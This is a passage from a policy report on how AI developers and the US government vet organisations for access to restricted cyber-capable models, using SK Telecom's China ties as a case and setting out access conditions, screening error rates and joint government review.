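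Wired also reported, citing the carrier's annual report, that the company had about $1.9 million of revenue from China in 2024, mostly from investments, and seven employees there. It found a remaining interest in UNISK worth roughly $17 million. The audited accounts in SK Telecom's *Form 6-K* confirm the UNISK figure but also include a much larger Chinese holding that the press reports left out.

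| Tie to China | Size | Status at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in China Unicom | About 6.6% | Sold in 2009 |
| UNISK, the venture with China Unicom | 49%, valued at 26 billion won (about $17 million) | Current |
| SK China Company, an SK Group affiliate | 27.3%, valued at 975 billion won (about $660 million) | Current |
| Revenue | About $1.9 million in 2024 | Current |
| Staff | Seven people | Current |

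SK Telecom's stake in SK China Company was worth about 37 times as much as its stake in UNISK, and made up over 40% of SK Telecom's investments in associates and joint ventures. The same figures appear in SK Telecom's *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual report to American regulators, so any vetting team could have found them. SK China Company had assets of about 3.7 trillion won in 2024 but revenue of only 72 billion won, which suggests it mainly holds investments.

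The stake also makes the revenue figure a little misleading, because companies don't count their share of an associate's profit as revenue. SK Telecom's share of the 2024 profits of SK China Company and UNISK was about 10 billion won (roughly $7.5 million), several times its reported revenue from China. Even so, that is less than 1% of the 1.28 trillion won that the carrier itself earned that year, and the $1.9 million of revenue from China is about 0.02% of its total revenue. These figures are consistent with SK Telecom's 2025 accounts, which describe a business that operates principally in Korea.

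China therefore has some leverage over SK Telecom, but not much. It could make the carrier's Chinese investments worthless, which would be painful but survivable. It could also pressure the seven employees, some of whom presumably work in the Beijing office listed in SK Telecom's 2024 annual report (2025). If those employees had no access to Mythos or its findings, they would have had little to hand over.

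The UNISK stake matters more than its low price suggests. SK Telecom still owns nearly half of the company, which it founded with a carrier the FCC has expelled. A vetting team should have asked what UNISK does today, whether it connects to SK Telecom's systems in Korea, and whether staff move between the two. The old shareholding in China Unicom matters much less, because SK Telecom sold it about 12 years before Washington restricted American investment in the carrier in 2021. Deals with Chinese state carriers were also ordinary business when SK Telecom bought the bonds.

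SK Telecom would have to disclose both holdings on an SF 328 adapted to adversary states, since each is above 10%, but it would fall far below the revenue thresholds. This would normally lead to a few follow-up questions and perhaps a condition about the Beijing staff.

The filings also show that SK Telecom's denial was too broad. *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다"* (서, 2026) reports the company's statement, made in Korean, that no part of it is linked with China. Taken literally, this is wrong. SK Telecom more likely meant that it had no ties of the kind officials alleged, and nothing in its accounts contradicts that. An answer that listed and explained the holdings would have been more convincing.

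FutureSearch, a forecasting company, called SK Telecom's known ties "historical or minor" and estimated a 20% chance that an organisation with substantial links to China had gained meaningful access to Mythos by 12 June. Its analysis mentions the UNISK stake but not SK China Company. The estimate also covers other recipients and evidence nobody outside government has seen, so it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

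### The rest of SK Group

SK Telecom belongs to SK Group, whose companies have large businesses in China in semiconductors, energy and other industries. Tom's Hardware wrote that the security concern was about the group, not the carrier. That may be right, but Wired, its source, only described the group's Chinese business and didn't report that officials had cited that business as their reason.

Shared computer systems are a more realistic concern than pressure on a sister company's business, because a hacker or an employee at one group company might be able to read files at another. Pressure is still possible, since China could threaten an SK factory and the group's leaders might give in and tell SK Telecom to hand over what Mythos had found. But that would require people in Seoul to commit a serious crime for a foreign government and keep quiet about it, and China would have easier ways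 to get the same information.

SK Telecom used to have much closer ties to SK Hynix, the chipmaker that runs the group's largest Chinese operations. It bought a controlling interest in SK Hynix in 2012 and remained its largest shareholder until November 2021, when it moved its 20.1% stake to a new holding company, SK Square. The two have been sister companies since then. If officials were worried about the group's factories in China, SK Hynix would have been the obvious recipient to question.

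### Samsung and SK Hynix as a test

SK Hynix makes memory chips in Wuxi and Dalian, and Samsung Electronics has a very large memory plant in Xi'an. Both companies have thousands of employees in China and billions of dollars in factories they could not move. By every measure in the SK Telecom table, their ties to China are far stronger than the carrier's. Yet both joined Glasswing in the same expansion, according to Korean media reports (Yoon, *SKT Joins Anthropic's 'Glasswing'... "Will Continue to Collaborate with Global Companies"*, 4 June), and there is no public account of a White House request to cut off either company.

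The government may not have treated the three companies as differently as this suggests. Both chipmakers were still completing final steps on 4 June, so there may have been no access to revoke when the White House made its request. Officials may also have raised concerns about the chipmakers privately. But if the reports are complete, the government objected to the Korean company with seven employees in China and accepted two chipmakers with thousands there.

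The size of a company's Chinese business can't explain that choice, and neither can membership of SK Group. Several other explanations fit better:

- *The sector.* Officials may regard any phone company with Chinese links as a special risk, as the FCC does. This separates the carrier from both chipmakers.
- *The partner.* SK Telecom still shares a venture with China Unicom, which the FCC has expelled. But SK Hynix has also had a Chinese partner with a government owner, an investment group belonging to the city of Wuxi, in its contract chipmaking business.
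- *Existing supervision.* Samsung and SK Hynix need US permission to bring American chipmaking tools into their Chinese plants, and received annual approvals for 2026. The Commerce Department therefore already knew those operations well.
- *The paperwork.* SK Telecom was one of the late additions that officials hadn't approved in advance. If the chipmakers were on the approved list, they had already passed a review that the carrier had missed.
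- *Secret intelligence.* The government may know something about SK Telecom that isn't in any filing.

The sector and the paperwork seem the most likely of these explanations, perhaps together. A phone company with a Chinese state partner would stand out on a list that officials were already annoyed to receive late. But only the sector, the partner and existing supervision could serve as principles for future cases, and the government hasn't publicly adopted any of them. Without a stated principle, a company in SK Telecom's position can't tell what it would have to change.

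The sector is also a doubtful guide to the risk of diversion. China's rule on reporting software flaws could apply to Samsung, which sells phones and chips in China, if Mythos found a flaw in one of those products. SK Telecom runs its network in Korea and would have much less to report. Under this rule, at least, the chipmakers pose a greater risk than the telecom company.

This isn't an argument for expelling Samsung and SK Hynix, whose products are in devices worldwide and are well worth securing. A consistent reviewer would ask all three companies the same questions and probably reach similar answers. Each could use the model from Korea, but its Chinese offices and ventures would have no access. The chipmakers would also need to agree with Anthropic in advance on how to handle flaws that Chinese rules might oblige them to report.

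### Employees' nationality is a separate matter

Shutting out an office in Beijing is different from shutting out Chinese citizens. An office there ties the organisation to China because it has a local address, a local employer and computers that local officials can seize. A Chinese engineer at Samsung in Suwon doesn't tie Samsung to China in this way, any more than an American engineer there ties it to the United States.

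The order of 12 June treated a Canadian programmer in California the same way as a user in Beijing. According to Wired, it would have been hard to sort users by nationality while protecting their privacy.

Article 7 is a reason to ask about nationality, since it applies to citizens and may still apply to them abroad. But nationality is a crude measure of how much pressure a state can put on a person. A Chinese citizen with a settled life and close family in Seoul may have little to fear from Beijing, while a naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai may have a lot. Applicants for a US security clearance must normally be American citizens, yet investigators still examine their foreign relatives, property and contacts for anything that could expose them to pressure.

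A developer that told recipients to keep all Chinese citizens off a model could also push them into breaking the law. South Korea's Labour Standards Act forbids employers to discriminate by nationality, and US law restricts discrimination by citizenship or national origin unless another law or a government contract requires it. Such a ban would also exclude many skilled engineers for little gain in security. The developer would do better to ask each recipient to name its users, say where they work, and interview the few with the widest access, regardless of nationality, about pressures they might face.

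## Deciding who gets access and on what conditions

After a vetting team has examined a recipient's owners and weaker ties, the developer can refuse access, grant it, or grant it with limits. Limits will often be best, because many worrying ties involve an office or venture that the recipient can keep away from the model. But a recipient with poor security may be unable to enforce those limits. OpenAI and Anthropic already set many suitable conditions, though their published programme rules mostly cover logins and permitted work, with little on foreign ties.

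### A decision table

The team first has to rate the ties, and three levels are probably enough:

- *Weak:* nobody whom an adversary state could easily pressure can reach the model or its findings. A roaming contract or a small sales business there would normally count as weak.
- *Separable:* the recipient has staff, ventures or large investments in the adversary state, but it can keep them away from the model and its findings.
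- *Controlling:* the state, or companies based there, can direct the people who would run the account.

The team also has to rate the recipient's security. Security is strong if outside auditors have recently tested the systems that will hold the findings and the recipient has a record of noticing and reporting break-ins promptly.

| Ties | Strong security | Weak security |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Admit on standard conditions | Give results only, until security improves |
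| Separable | Admit, but keep the exposed offices and ventures out | Postpone direct access; hand over flaws in its own code together with the fixes |
| Controlling | Refuse | Refuse |

A recipient with weak foreign ties and strong security is the easy case. The main remaining danger is a dishonest employee, and the standard conditions address that as well as any measure can.

When a recipient has weak foreign ties and weak security, the main danger is theft. A hospital supplier with weak passwords still needs its software repaired, so the developer can have a security firm run the model and give the supplier only the results. The supplier may lose little under this arrangement. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that hospitals and utilities often lack the staff and money to turn access to a model into working defences.

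A company with separable ties and strong security can usually keep most of the benefit by doing the work in its home country.

The hardest case is a recipient whose foreign ties can be separated from the rest of the organization but whose security is weak. A promise to keep its Beijing office from using the model offers little protection if the head office can't tell who is on its network. Even sharing only a list of the flaws the model finds is dangerous, because the list could be stolen. The developer should therefore release each flaw with a suggested fix, which shortens the time in which a thief could exploit it.

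When foreign ties amount to control of a company, strong security doesn't help, because it protects against outsiders and the danger comes from the people in charge. If security is weak, other thieves may get in too. A company that the developer refuses can still install patches that software makers publish.

On the public evidence, SK Telecom's ties are separable. Its security rating depends on how well its repairs after the 2025 breach worked, which an outside test could establish. Under the table, SK Telecom would therefore either be admitted without its Beijing staff and the UNISK venture, or receive results only. Refusal would require evidence that China could direct its managers, and officials have published none.

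A recipient's importance shouldn't change its row in the table, but when many people depend on a recipient, that justifies more effort, such as paying for an audit or helping the recipient fix its systems.

### What each condition achieves

Standard conditions differ by developer. The table below compares the tiers for offensive testing, using Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program rules, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guide, and the contract addendum OpenAI used in August.

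| Condition | Diversion route it mainly narrows | Anthropic, Red Team Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named users, strong login | Access spreading; stolen logins | Up to 75 people from the team named in the application; phishing-resistant login; background checks | Approved user accounts; single sign-on |
| Fixed locations | Stolen logins; use from exposed offices | No location rule, but company-controlled devices and outbound network controls | By default, only listed internet addresses can reach GPT-6 Cyber through the programming interface |
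| Own systems only | Work for an adversary | Own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug-bounty research | Systems the customer owns, operates or has permission to test |
| No sharing | Access spreading | Separate approval for each account; outside testing firms apply themselves | No sharing or resale without written consent |
| Rules for reporting flaws | Flaws passed on | Responsible disclosure, under the Glasswing terms of May 2026 | Responsible disclosure allowed, without detailed rules |
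| Usage caps | Outputs training a rival | No volume cap in the programme rules | No volume cap in the programme rules |
| Logging | All routes, mostly afterwards | Data retention, with some exemptions | Data retention by default; extra safety processing for most projects without it |

*Named users.* A phishing-resistant login relies on a secret that stays inside a device, so a fake login page can't capture it. Individuals in OpenAI's programme have needed a physical security key since 1 October. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that such a key makes it much harder for an attacker to copy a login or reuse it after stealing a password. Programs log in with a different kind of key, which is a long password. Anthropic has organisations replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December its Defense tier will no longer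 accept long-lived ones. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its tier's limit on numbers, every workspace there loses the special access until the number falls. These controls don't stop an approved user who is working for someone else.

*Fixed locations.* A recipient that gives OpenAI only its Seoul addresses nominally excludes its Beijing office. But an employee in Beijing could still connect to a computer in Seoul and send requests from there, so the recipient must also block that kind of remote connection.

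A condition that recipients test only their own systems is easiest to enforce when the target is live, because a request to break into a stranger's website stands out. The condition is much weaker for widely used software such as Linux, because scanning the recipient's own copy also finds the flaws in everyone else's.

OpenAI limits use to the customer's "own personnel" and bars sharing with third parties, but the addendum doesn't specify whether a sister company is a third party. For a conglomerate such as SK Group, the contract should list the legal entities whose staff may use the model and exclude all others by default.

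*Reporting flaws.* Glasswing members originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that they can now share them with other security teams, regulators, software maintainers and the press, under the usual norms of responsible disclosure. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, dates the new terms to May. Sharing helps others who run the same software, but the terms need to name the permitted regulators, because China's industry ministry is a regulator too. A contract also can't cancel a recipient's legal duty to report flaws to that ministry. The AI developer may have to bar recipients from scanning products covered by that duty until their makers have engineers ready to patch within days.

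A usage cap limits how much material a recipient can collect to train another model. But the researchers in Shanghai needed only about 5,000 answers for their experiment, fewer than an honest recipient might generate by scanning one large program. Caps work better if the developer sets each cap for a particular job and asks questions when a recipient far exceeds it.

Logs can expose a suspicious pattern, and after a leak they show which flaws the recipient had seen. They also contain customers' code and details of unpatched flaws, which makes them a target. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to retreat from compulsory storage in September after large customers objected. In August, OpenAI had announced a system that checks for misuse without keeping prompts and answers.

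Anthropic still requires data retention in its cyber programme, except for organisations that already have an exemption, and plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. Customer-controlled storage seems reasonable for a recipient with weak ties, but probably not for one with separable ties, because the recipient would control the evidence if it were investigated.

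### How the developers check, and what they leave out

Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have most of these controls, so it partly relies on their word. A company's in-house testing team must also supply some proof of its security programme. An outside security certificate is good evidence. Anthropic also accepts the cybersecurity section of an annual report, which is weaker evidence because the company writes it.

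OpenAI first has Persona, an identity-checking firm, verify the business, and then carries out its own "eligibility and suitability checks". In its *Request Daybreak Access* form, OpenAI tells applicants that it doesn't expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

Neither company's programme rules set conditions on recipients' offices or ventures in adversary states. Anthropic's general ban, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), covers companies with majority Chinese ownership, and either company may ask more in private. But a recipient with separable ties could meet every published condition while its engineers in Shanghai used the model.

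OpenAI's contract requires customers to report any material change to the information in their application, and OpenAI treats a false answer as a serious breach. A simple improvement would be for the application to ask about major shareholders and about staff in adversary states, because the recipient would then also have to report a new Chinese investor or a new office in Shanghai.

### How often a warning would be wrong

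Developers also have to decide how much to trust their own screening. In an invented example, a programme has 160 recipients, 2 of which would divert the model's abilities. The screening flags 90% of recipients that would divert them and 10% of those that would not.

| | Would divert | Would not divert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 15.8 | 17.6 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 142.2 | 142.4 |
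| Total | 2 | 158 | 160 |

The screening flags about 18 recipients, but only about 2 of them are real diverters. About nine in ten flags are therefore wrong, even though the test is 90% accurate, because honest recipients are so much more common than diverters.

The flag is still a strong reason to look more closely at these 18 recipients and spend less time on the rest. It raises the probability of diversion from about 1% to about 10%, while the probability for a recipient without a flag is only about 0.1%.

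It is a poor reason to refuse all 18. The developer would turn away about nine honest defenders for each diverter it stopped, so refusal would make sense only if one diversion did more than nine times as much harm as wrongly excluding one defender. This could be true for a model that writes exploits. But the developer has options between full access and none, and a second check is a much smaller burden than nine refusals.

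Suppose a second check confirms 80% of the flagged diverters and clears 90% of the flagged honest recipients. About 3 recipients would remain under suspicion, and roughly half of them would be real diverters. The second check helps this much only if it uses new evidence. If both checks rely on the same database of Chinese shareholders, an error in it will mislead the team both times.

The true figures are unknown. If 10 of the 160 would divert, the same screening would flag about 24, and about 9 of those flags would be correct. The screening could also do worse than in the example, because a programme full of multinationals will have many members with an office in China, and flagging all of them would wrongly flag far more than 10% of the honest members.

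A flag also differs from an established fact. If the team has confirmed that a Chinese company owns 80% of an applicant, the developer can refuse under its ownership rule without estimating anyone's intentions. A possible database match, or an official's mention of unspecified "ties", is only a reason to investigate. In the meantime, the developer can offer something less than direct access. Anthropic already gives applicants to its higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their request.

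### The case for wide access and the case for narrow access

The harm from a wrongful refusal depends on how many defenders need these models. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued for *differential access*, in which developers shape access so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk models widely, manage access to riskier ones through tiers and checks, and give only a few defenders access to the most dangerous ones.

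The IAPS report sorted defenders by how much depends on them and how securely they could use a model. Ties to adversary states were one of many criteria. The report gave priority to critical organisations, including those with poor security, which would need extra support.

The argument for narrow access starts from the fact that each additional recipient adds another place where something can go wrong. If, hypothetically, each recipient had an independent 1% chance of a leak, a programme with 50 members would have about a 40% chance of at least one, and a programme with 200 would have about an 87% chance. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, warn that a restricted programme creates a valuable target and depends on every partner's ability to protect its access.

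Narrow access also preserves the defenders' head start. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the 2025 report, agree but think the time is easily wasted. They estimate that open models are about eight months behind the leading ones, and note that restrictions leave many defenders without tools and make a developer's claims harder to verify. They want governments to help choose the defenders most in need, turn the models into usable products and send engineers to install them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly calls for widespread but safe deployment alongside trusted-access programmes.

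Anthropic has accepted much of the argument for wide access. When it expanded Glasswing to about 200 organisations in June, it said hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also said nobody had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release, though it released Fable 5 with new safeguards a week later.

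The disagreement is mostly about how long the head start lasts and whether defenders need to use the model themselves. If open models are eight months behind, a three-month vetting process uses up more than a third of the head start, so speed is part of good vetting. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks but says decisions are taking longer because of high demand.

Many defenders don't need direct access. Anthropic's rules allow an approved security firm to run the model for its customers. The customers send no requests to the model and receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest giving priority to such firms and to cloud providers because each reaches many organisations. If a firm has 500 customers, vetting it thoroughly could replace a hurried check of each customer. But the firm may hold details of unpatched flaws in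 all 500 customers' systems, so its own foreign ties and security deserve the strictest review.

Sharing results with many defenders and giving fewer of them direct access seems the best way to combine the two positions. Ee and Kraprayoon also stress that important parts of the world's digital infrastructure lie outside the United States. A programme that refused every company with some link to China would exclude many of the companies that run those parts.

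### Who decides inside the developer

The developer's staff have to make these decisions while their employer competes for customers. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that AI companies have become gatekeepers for strategically important technology, and that their commercial incentives don't always match public goals.

A sensible arrangement would give the decision to a small group of security, legal and policy staff, with one named person responsible for it. Sales staff know the customer and can supply facts, but they shouldn't vote, and their bonuses shouldn't depend on the result. The named person should be able to refuse a large customer without asking the sales department.

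Both companies separate access from purchase to some extent. OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee Daybreak access. Anthropic sends customers who ask about limited models to their account team, but takes applications to its cyber programme through a separate verification portal. An account team is a natural first contact, so the referral is little evidence of who decides. Neither company names the decision-makers in its programme rules.

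When it decides, the group should write down the facts it relied on and their sources, its ratings for ties and security, the conditions it set, and what would change its mind. A later reviewer can then check whether the group treated two similar applicants alike, which outsiders cannot do for SK Telecom and the Korean chipmakers.

The applicant should get a shorter version of the reasons for a refusal. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days and advises them to do so if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. Reapplying is useful only if the applicant knows what was missing. A company can fix the problem if it is told "Your Shanghai office administers the servers that would hold the findings", but not if it is told only "ties to China". Where part of the reason is secret, the developer can at least say whether the problem is ownership, staff or security.

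Decisions also go out of date. A yearly re-check would catch slow changes, but some events should prompt one immediately, such as a new large shareholder, a merger, a serious breach or a new office in an adversary state. The developer should also re-check a recipient before giving it a much stronger model than the one it was approved for. OpenAI already does some of this by requiring organisations with Daybreak Red access to get separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

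### SK Telecom's investment in Anthropic

The most awkward applicant for such a group may be one that owns part of the developer. SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, and *Anthropic's record IPO* (Lee, 2026) puts the carrier's total commitment since then at about $200 million. On 10 June 2026, six days after SK Telecom announced its access to Mythos, its chief executive told reporters in Tokyo that the company had recently invested again. He said it got the opportunity because it was an early investor, according to the Korean news site iNews24.

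There is no public evidence that SK Telecom's investment affected Anthropic's decisions to give it access and later cut it off. SK Telecom was an obvious candidate for an expansion into communications companies, with or without the shares. Anthropic also ended the access quickly when the White House asked, but this is weak evidence of impartiality because refusing would have hurt the company.

People deciding on access have a conflict of interest when they have a reason to prefer one answer, even if they don't act on it. A developer vetting its own investor might be lenient to protect the relationship, or unusually harsh to show officials that the investor gets no favours. Either would be unfair to someone and hard for outsiders to detect.

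When an investor applies for access, the developer can record the investment in the file, exclude anyone who manages the investor relationship from the review, and tell the government about the investment if officials are reviewing the same application. The developer could also give a second reviewer a copy of the file that omits the investment. If the two reviewers disagreed, somebody senior would have to explain why. These steps would be better than refusing all investors. Amazon and Google, for example, are both major investors in Anthropic, and both were launch members of Glasswing because they run software that much of the world depends on.

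The investment also affects how much SK Telecom would lose by helping China. Its half-year report valued the Anthropic stake at 3.505 trillion won at the end of June (전, 2026, *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법*). That is about three and a half times the value of its holdings in SK China Company and UNISK at the end of 2024. Its managers therefore had a financial reason to protect the model, but that would not restrain a dishonest employee or a hacker.

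If SK Telecom sold its shares in Anthropic, the sale would remove Anthropic's conflict of interest and part of SK Telecom's reason for loyalty. Lee reports that SK Telecom is considering a sale, and that its stake was worth about $3.75 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading in November. A developer that had counted such a stake in a recipient's favour would need to check that recipient again after a sale.

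## Agreeing the list of recipients with the government

After a developer has decided whom to admit, it may still have to agree the list with US officials. These officials have no general legal power to approve recipients, but they have influenced several lists since the spring of 2026. An executive order of June 2026 makes this cooperation voluntary, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that month that the government was approving customers one at a time. The White House says it approves nobody. The administration has kept its framework for these decisions secret, so a developer that wants a predictable process has to build much of it itself.

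### What each side knows

The developer has the contract, the application, the names of the users and, if it keeps logs, their requests. If someone at a bank starts scanning software that the bank doesn't use, the developer can notice. It knows much less about what the bank's managers do elsewhere.

A government can learn things about applicants that they would not disclose themselves. Intelligence agencies intercept messages, recruit informants and study the computers that foreign hackers use. Other departments hold export licence files and records of past inquiries into foreign owners. A developer can't find most of this in company registers.

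Officials often can't tell the developer what they know. Suppose an informant in a Chinese ministry reports that an engineer at a European carrier is selling documents to the ministry. If US officials told the developer, and the developer asked the carrier about the engineer, the ministry might identify the informant. The officials may therefore say only that they object to the carrier.

If officials object to a recipient without giving a reason, a mistaken objection is hard to correct. They may have confused two companies with similar names, or be relying on an old shareholding like the China Unicom stake that SK Telecom sold in 2009. The developer might spot the mistake within minutes if it knew the reason. It can reduce this problem by having a few employees with security clearances, so that officials can show them evidence in confidence. Those employees couldn't repeat the evidence to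 the applicant, but they could compare it with the contract and the logs.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced its second group of Glasswing members, so officials were already discussing recipients with Anthropic before any formal process existed. The White House had opposed an earlier plan to add about 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power.

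*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for models that reach the test's threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Developers can't run the classified test themselves, so the law firm Latham & Watkins advises those whose models have significant cyber abilities to expect to have to ask the government whether their models are covered.

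A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Under the order, the 30 days come before the first outside recipients get the model, although press accounts often describe them as coming before its public release. If a developer wants recipients to start on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 1 September, and the public release might be months later.

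The framework should also let developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. But the order doesn't define a trusted partner, set criteria for choosing one or provide a way to settle disagreements. It also doesn't mention foreign ties in this context, so an official who objects to a company's Chinese business has to take that criterion from another source.

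Another clause rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president would have needed authority from a statute to impose one lawfully.

The clause offers developers less protection than it may seem to. The order's final section preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's export controls, which the department used against Anthropic ten days later. That section also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials keep off a list can't sue under the order, though it might have other grounds.

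### The GPT-5.6 preview

The first public test of joint selection came in late June, while the framework was unfinished. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone, but on 26 June it began a limited preview for about 20 companies.

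Accounts differ on who chose those companies. In a memo to employees, Altman said that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's public *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* more mildly described the recipients as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials only received a list. A White House official later told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing and scope of releases.

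The White House is right about the law, but Altman's memo is probably the more accurate account of what happened. Altman was in a position to know and was explaining the arrangement to employees who had to carry it out. The White House had a reason to avoid the word "approval" because its own order had ruled out mandatory preclearance. OpenAI could have refused the request, but the government had forced Anthropic's newest models offline only two weeks earlier. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes that action as an implicit threat to every other developer.

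Nobody has said publicly whether officials rejected any customer or looked at customers' owners, foreign offices or security. The recipients appear to be exclusively American, according to *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary that the think tank Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of the preview. If so, officials may have avoided most questions about foreign ties by leaving foreign companies out.

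In a post on X, Altman accepted the case for extensive safety tests but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to the security news site teiss. Safety testing and customer vetting are easy to separate in principle. Government experts can test a model for dangerous abilities without knowing who its customers are, and checking who owns a customer doesn't require access to the model.

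The preview lasted 13 days, until OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. During that time, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A recipient list used for only 13 days needs less scrutiny than one for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic doesn't plan to offer to everyone without checks.

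### Gold Eagle and the claim that officials would choose recipients

In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies share reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. CNBC then reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House would use the clearinghouse to decide which companies could have new models. One of CNBC's sources said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases. That would have ended Anthropic and OpenAI's practice of picking the members of their own programmes. A White House official again replied that these decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

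The official documents don't support the claim about Gold Eagle. The executive order tasks the clearinghouse with coordinating scans, confirming flaws and distributing patches. The White House (2026) described the same work at the launch and did not mention approving recipients. The order leaves the choice of trusted partners to the separate framework for covered models.

The claim that Gold Eagle would approve recipients comes from one anonymous CNBC source, and later reports about the framework don't confirm it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes also continued to take applications in the autumn. The source may still have been describing something real, because the Treasury, the NSA and CISA have leading roles in both the clearinghouse and the framework, so the same officials could discuss both a company's flaw reports and its access to a model.

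Gold Eagle could help with vetting even if it never approves anyone. A recipient that promptly reports its findings to Gold Eagle leaves a thief less time to exploit them. Its reports would also show officials that it is using the model for defence, although a dishonest recipient could report some flaws and hold back others.

### The unpublished framework

The administration said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, and it went over the contents with companies at the White House the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present and that the participants agreed to the arrangement. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only companies in the process would get the framework's details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

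People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the government's 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Various officials take part in the review, and no single agency is in charge.

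A developer settling its list of recipients needs to know who can speak for all the government offices involved, and the reported contents don't identify anyone. In June and July, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its release, CAISI tested the model, and the Commerce Department controlled access to Anthropic's models. A favorable answer from one of these offices may not commit the others.

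The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique.

### The releases of autumn 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages on 3 September, starting with selected customers. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reported that the first version was limited to defensive uses and that OpenAI would gradually open the model's advanced functions through Daybreak. From the outside, the release resembled the GPT-5.6 preview, but there is no clear public evidence that officials approved the first customers.

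| Release | First recipients | Government's part in choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, limited return on 26 June | American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Approved the limited release |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | About 20 companies | Approved each customer, according to Altman |
| GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | Selected customers | Not publicly established |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access, from 6 October | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | Reviews every application with Anthropic |

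Anthropic's Specialized Access tier is the clearest public example since the summer of a company and the government choosing recipients together. Anthropic reserves joint review for this tier, so a hospital that only wants help with malware can get an answer without waiting for the US government. This division seems sensible, although Anthropic hasn't published what officials check or whether they can veto an applicant.

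A release can be delayed after the developer and the government have agreed the list of recipients. In late September OpenAI pulled a planned release over security worries, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected GPT-6.1 to be late as a result. If a delay lasts months, a recipient may change owners or suffer a breach in that time, so the developer should vet the recipients again before giving them access.

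### Secrecy, favouritism and delay

Both left- and right-wing groups object to joint selection. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of these groups wants the review framework published. Large developers have seen it, while most developers of open models have had to guess what it says. Recipients are even worse off, because a foreign carrier that wants to qualify as a trusted partner can't find out what would disqualify it.

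Officials have good reason to keep some of this secret, because details of the test could show an adversary which abilities the NSA can measure, and the evidence against a company could expose an informant. The White House had already told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026).

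This reasoning is much weaker for the criteria. Treasury publishes its 50 percent rule even though a blocked owner can respond by selling a few shares, because companies can't follow a rule they haven't seen. Officials could publish what they ask about owners, staff and security without revealing what they know about any applicant. They could also publish how many names they reject each year.

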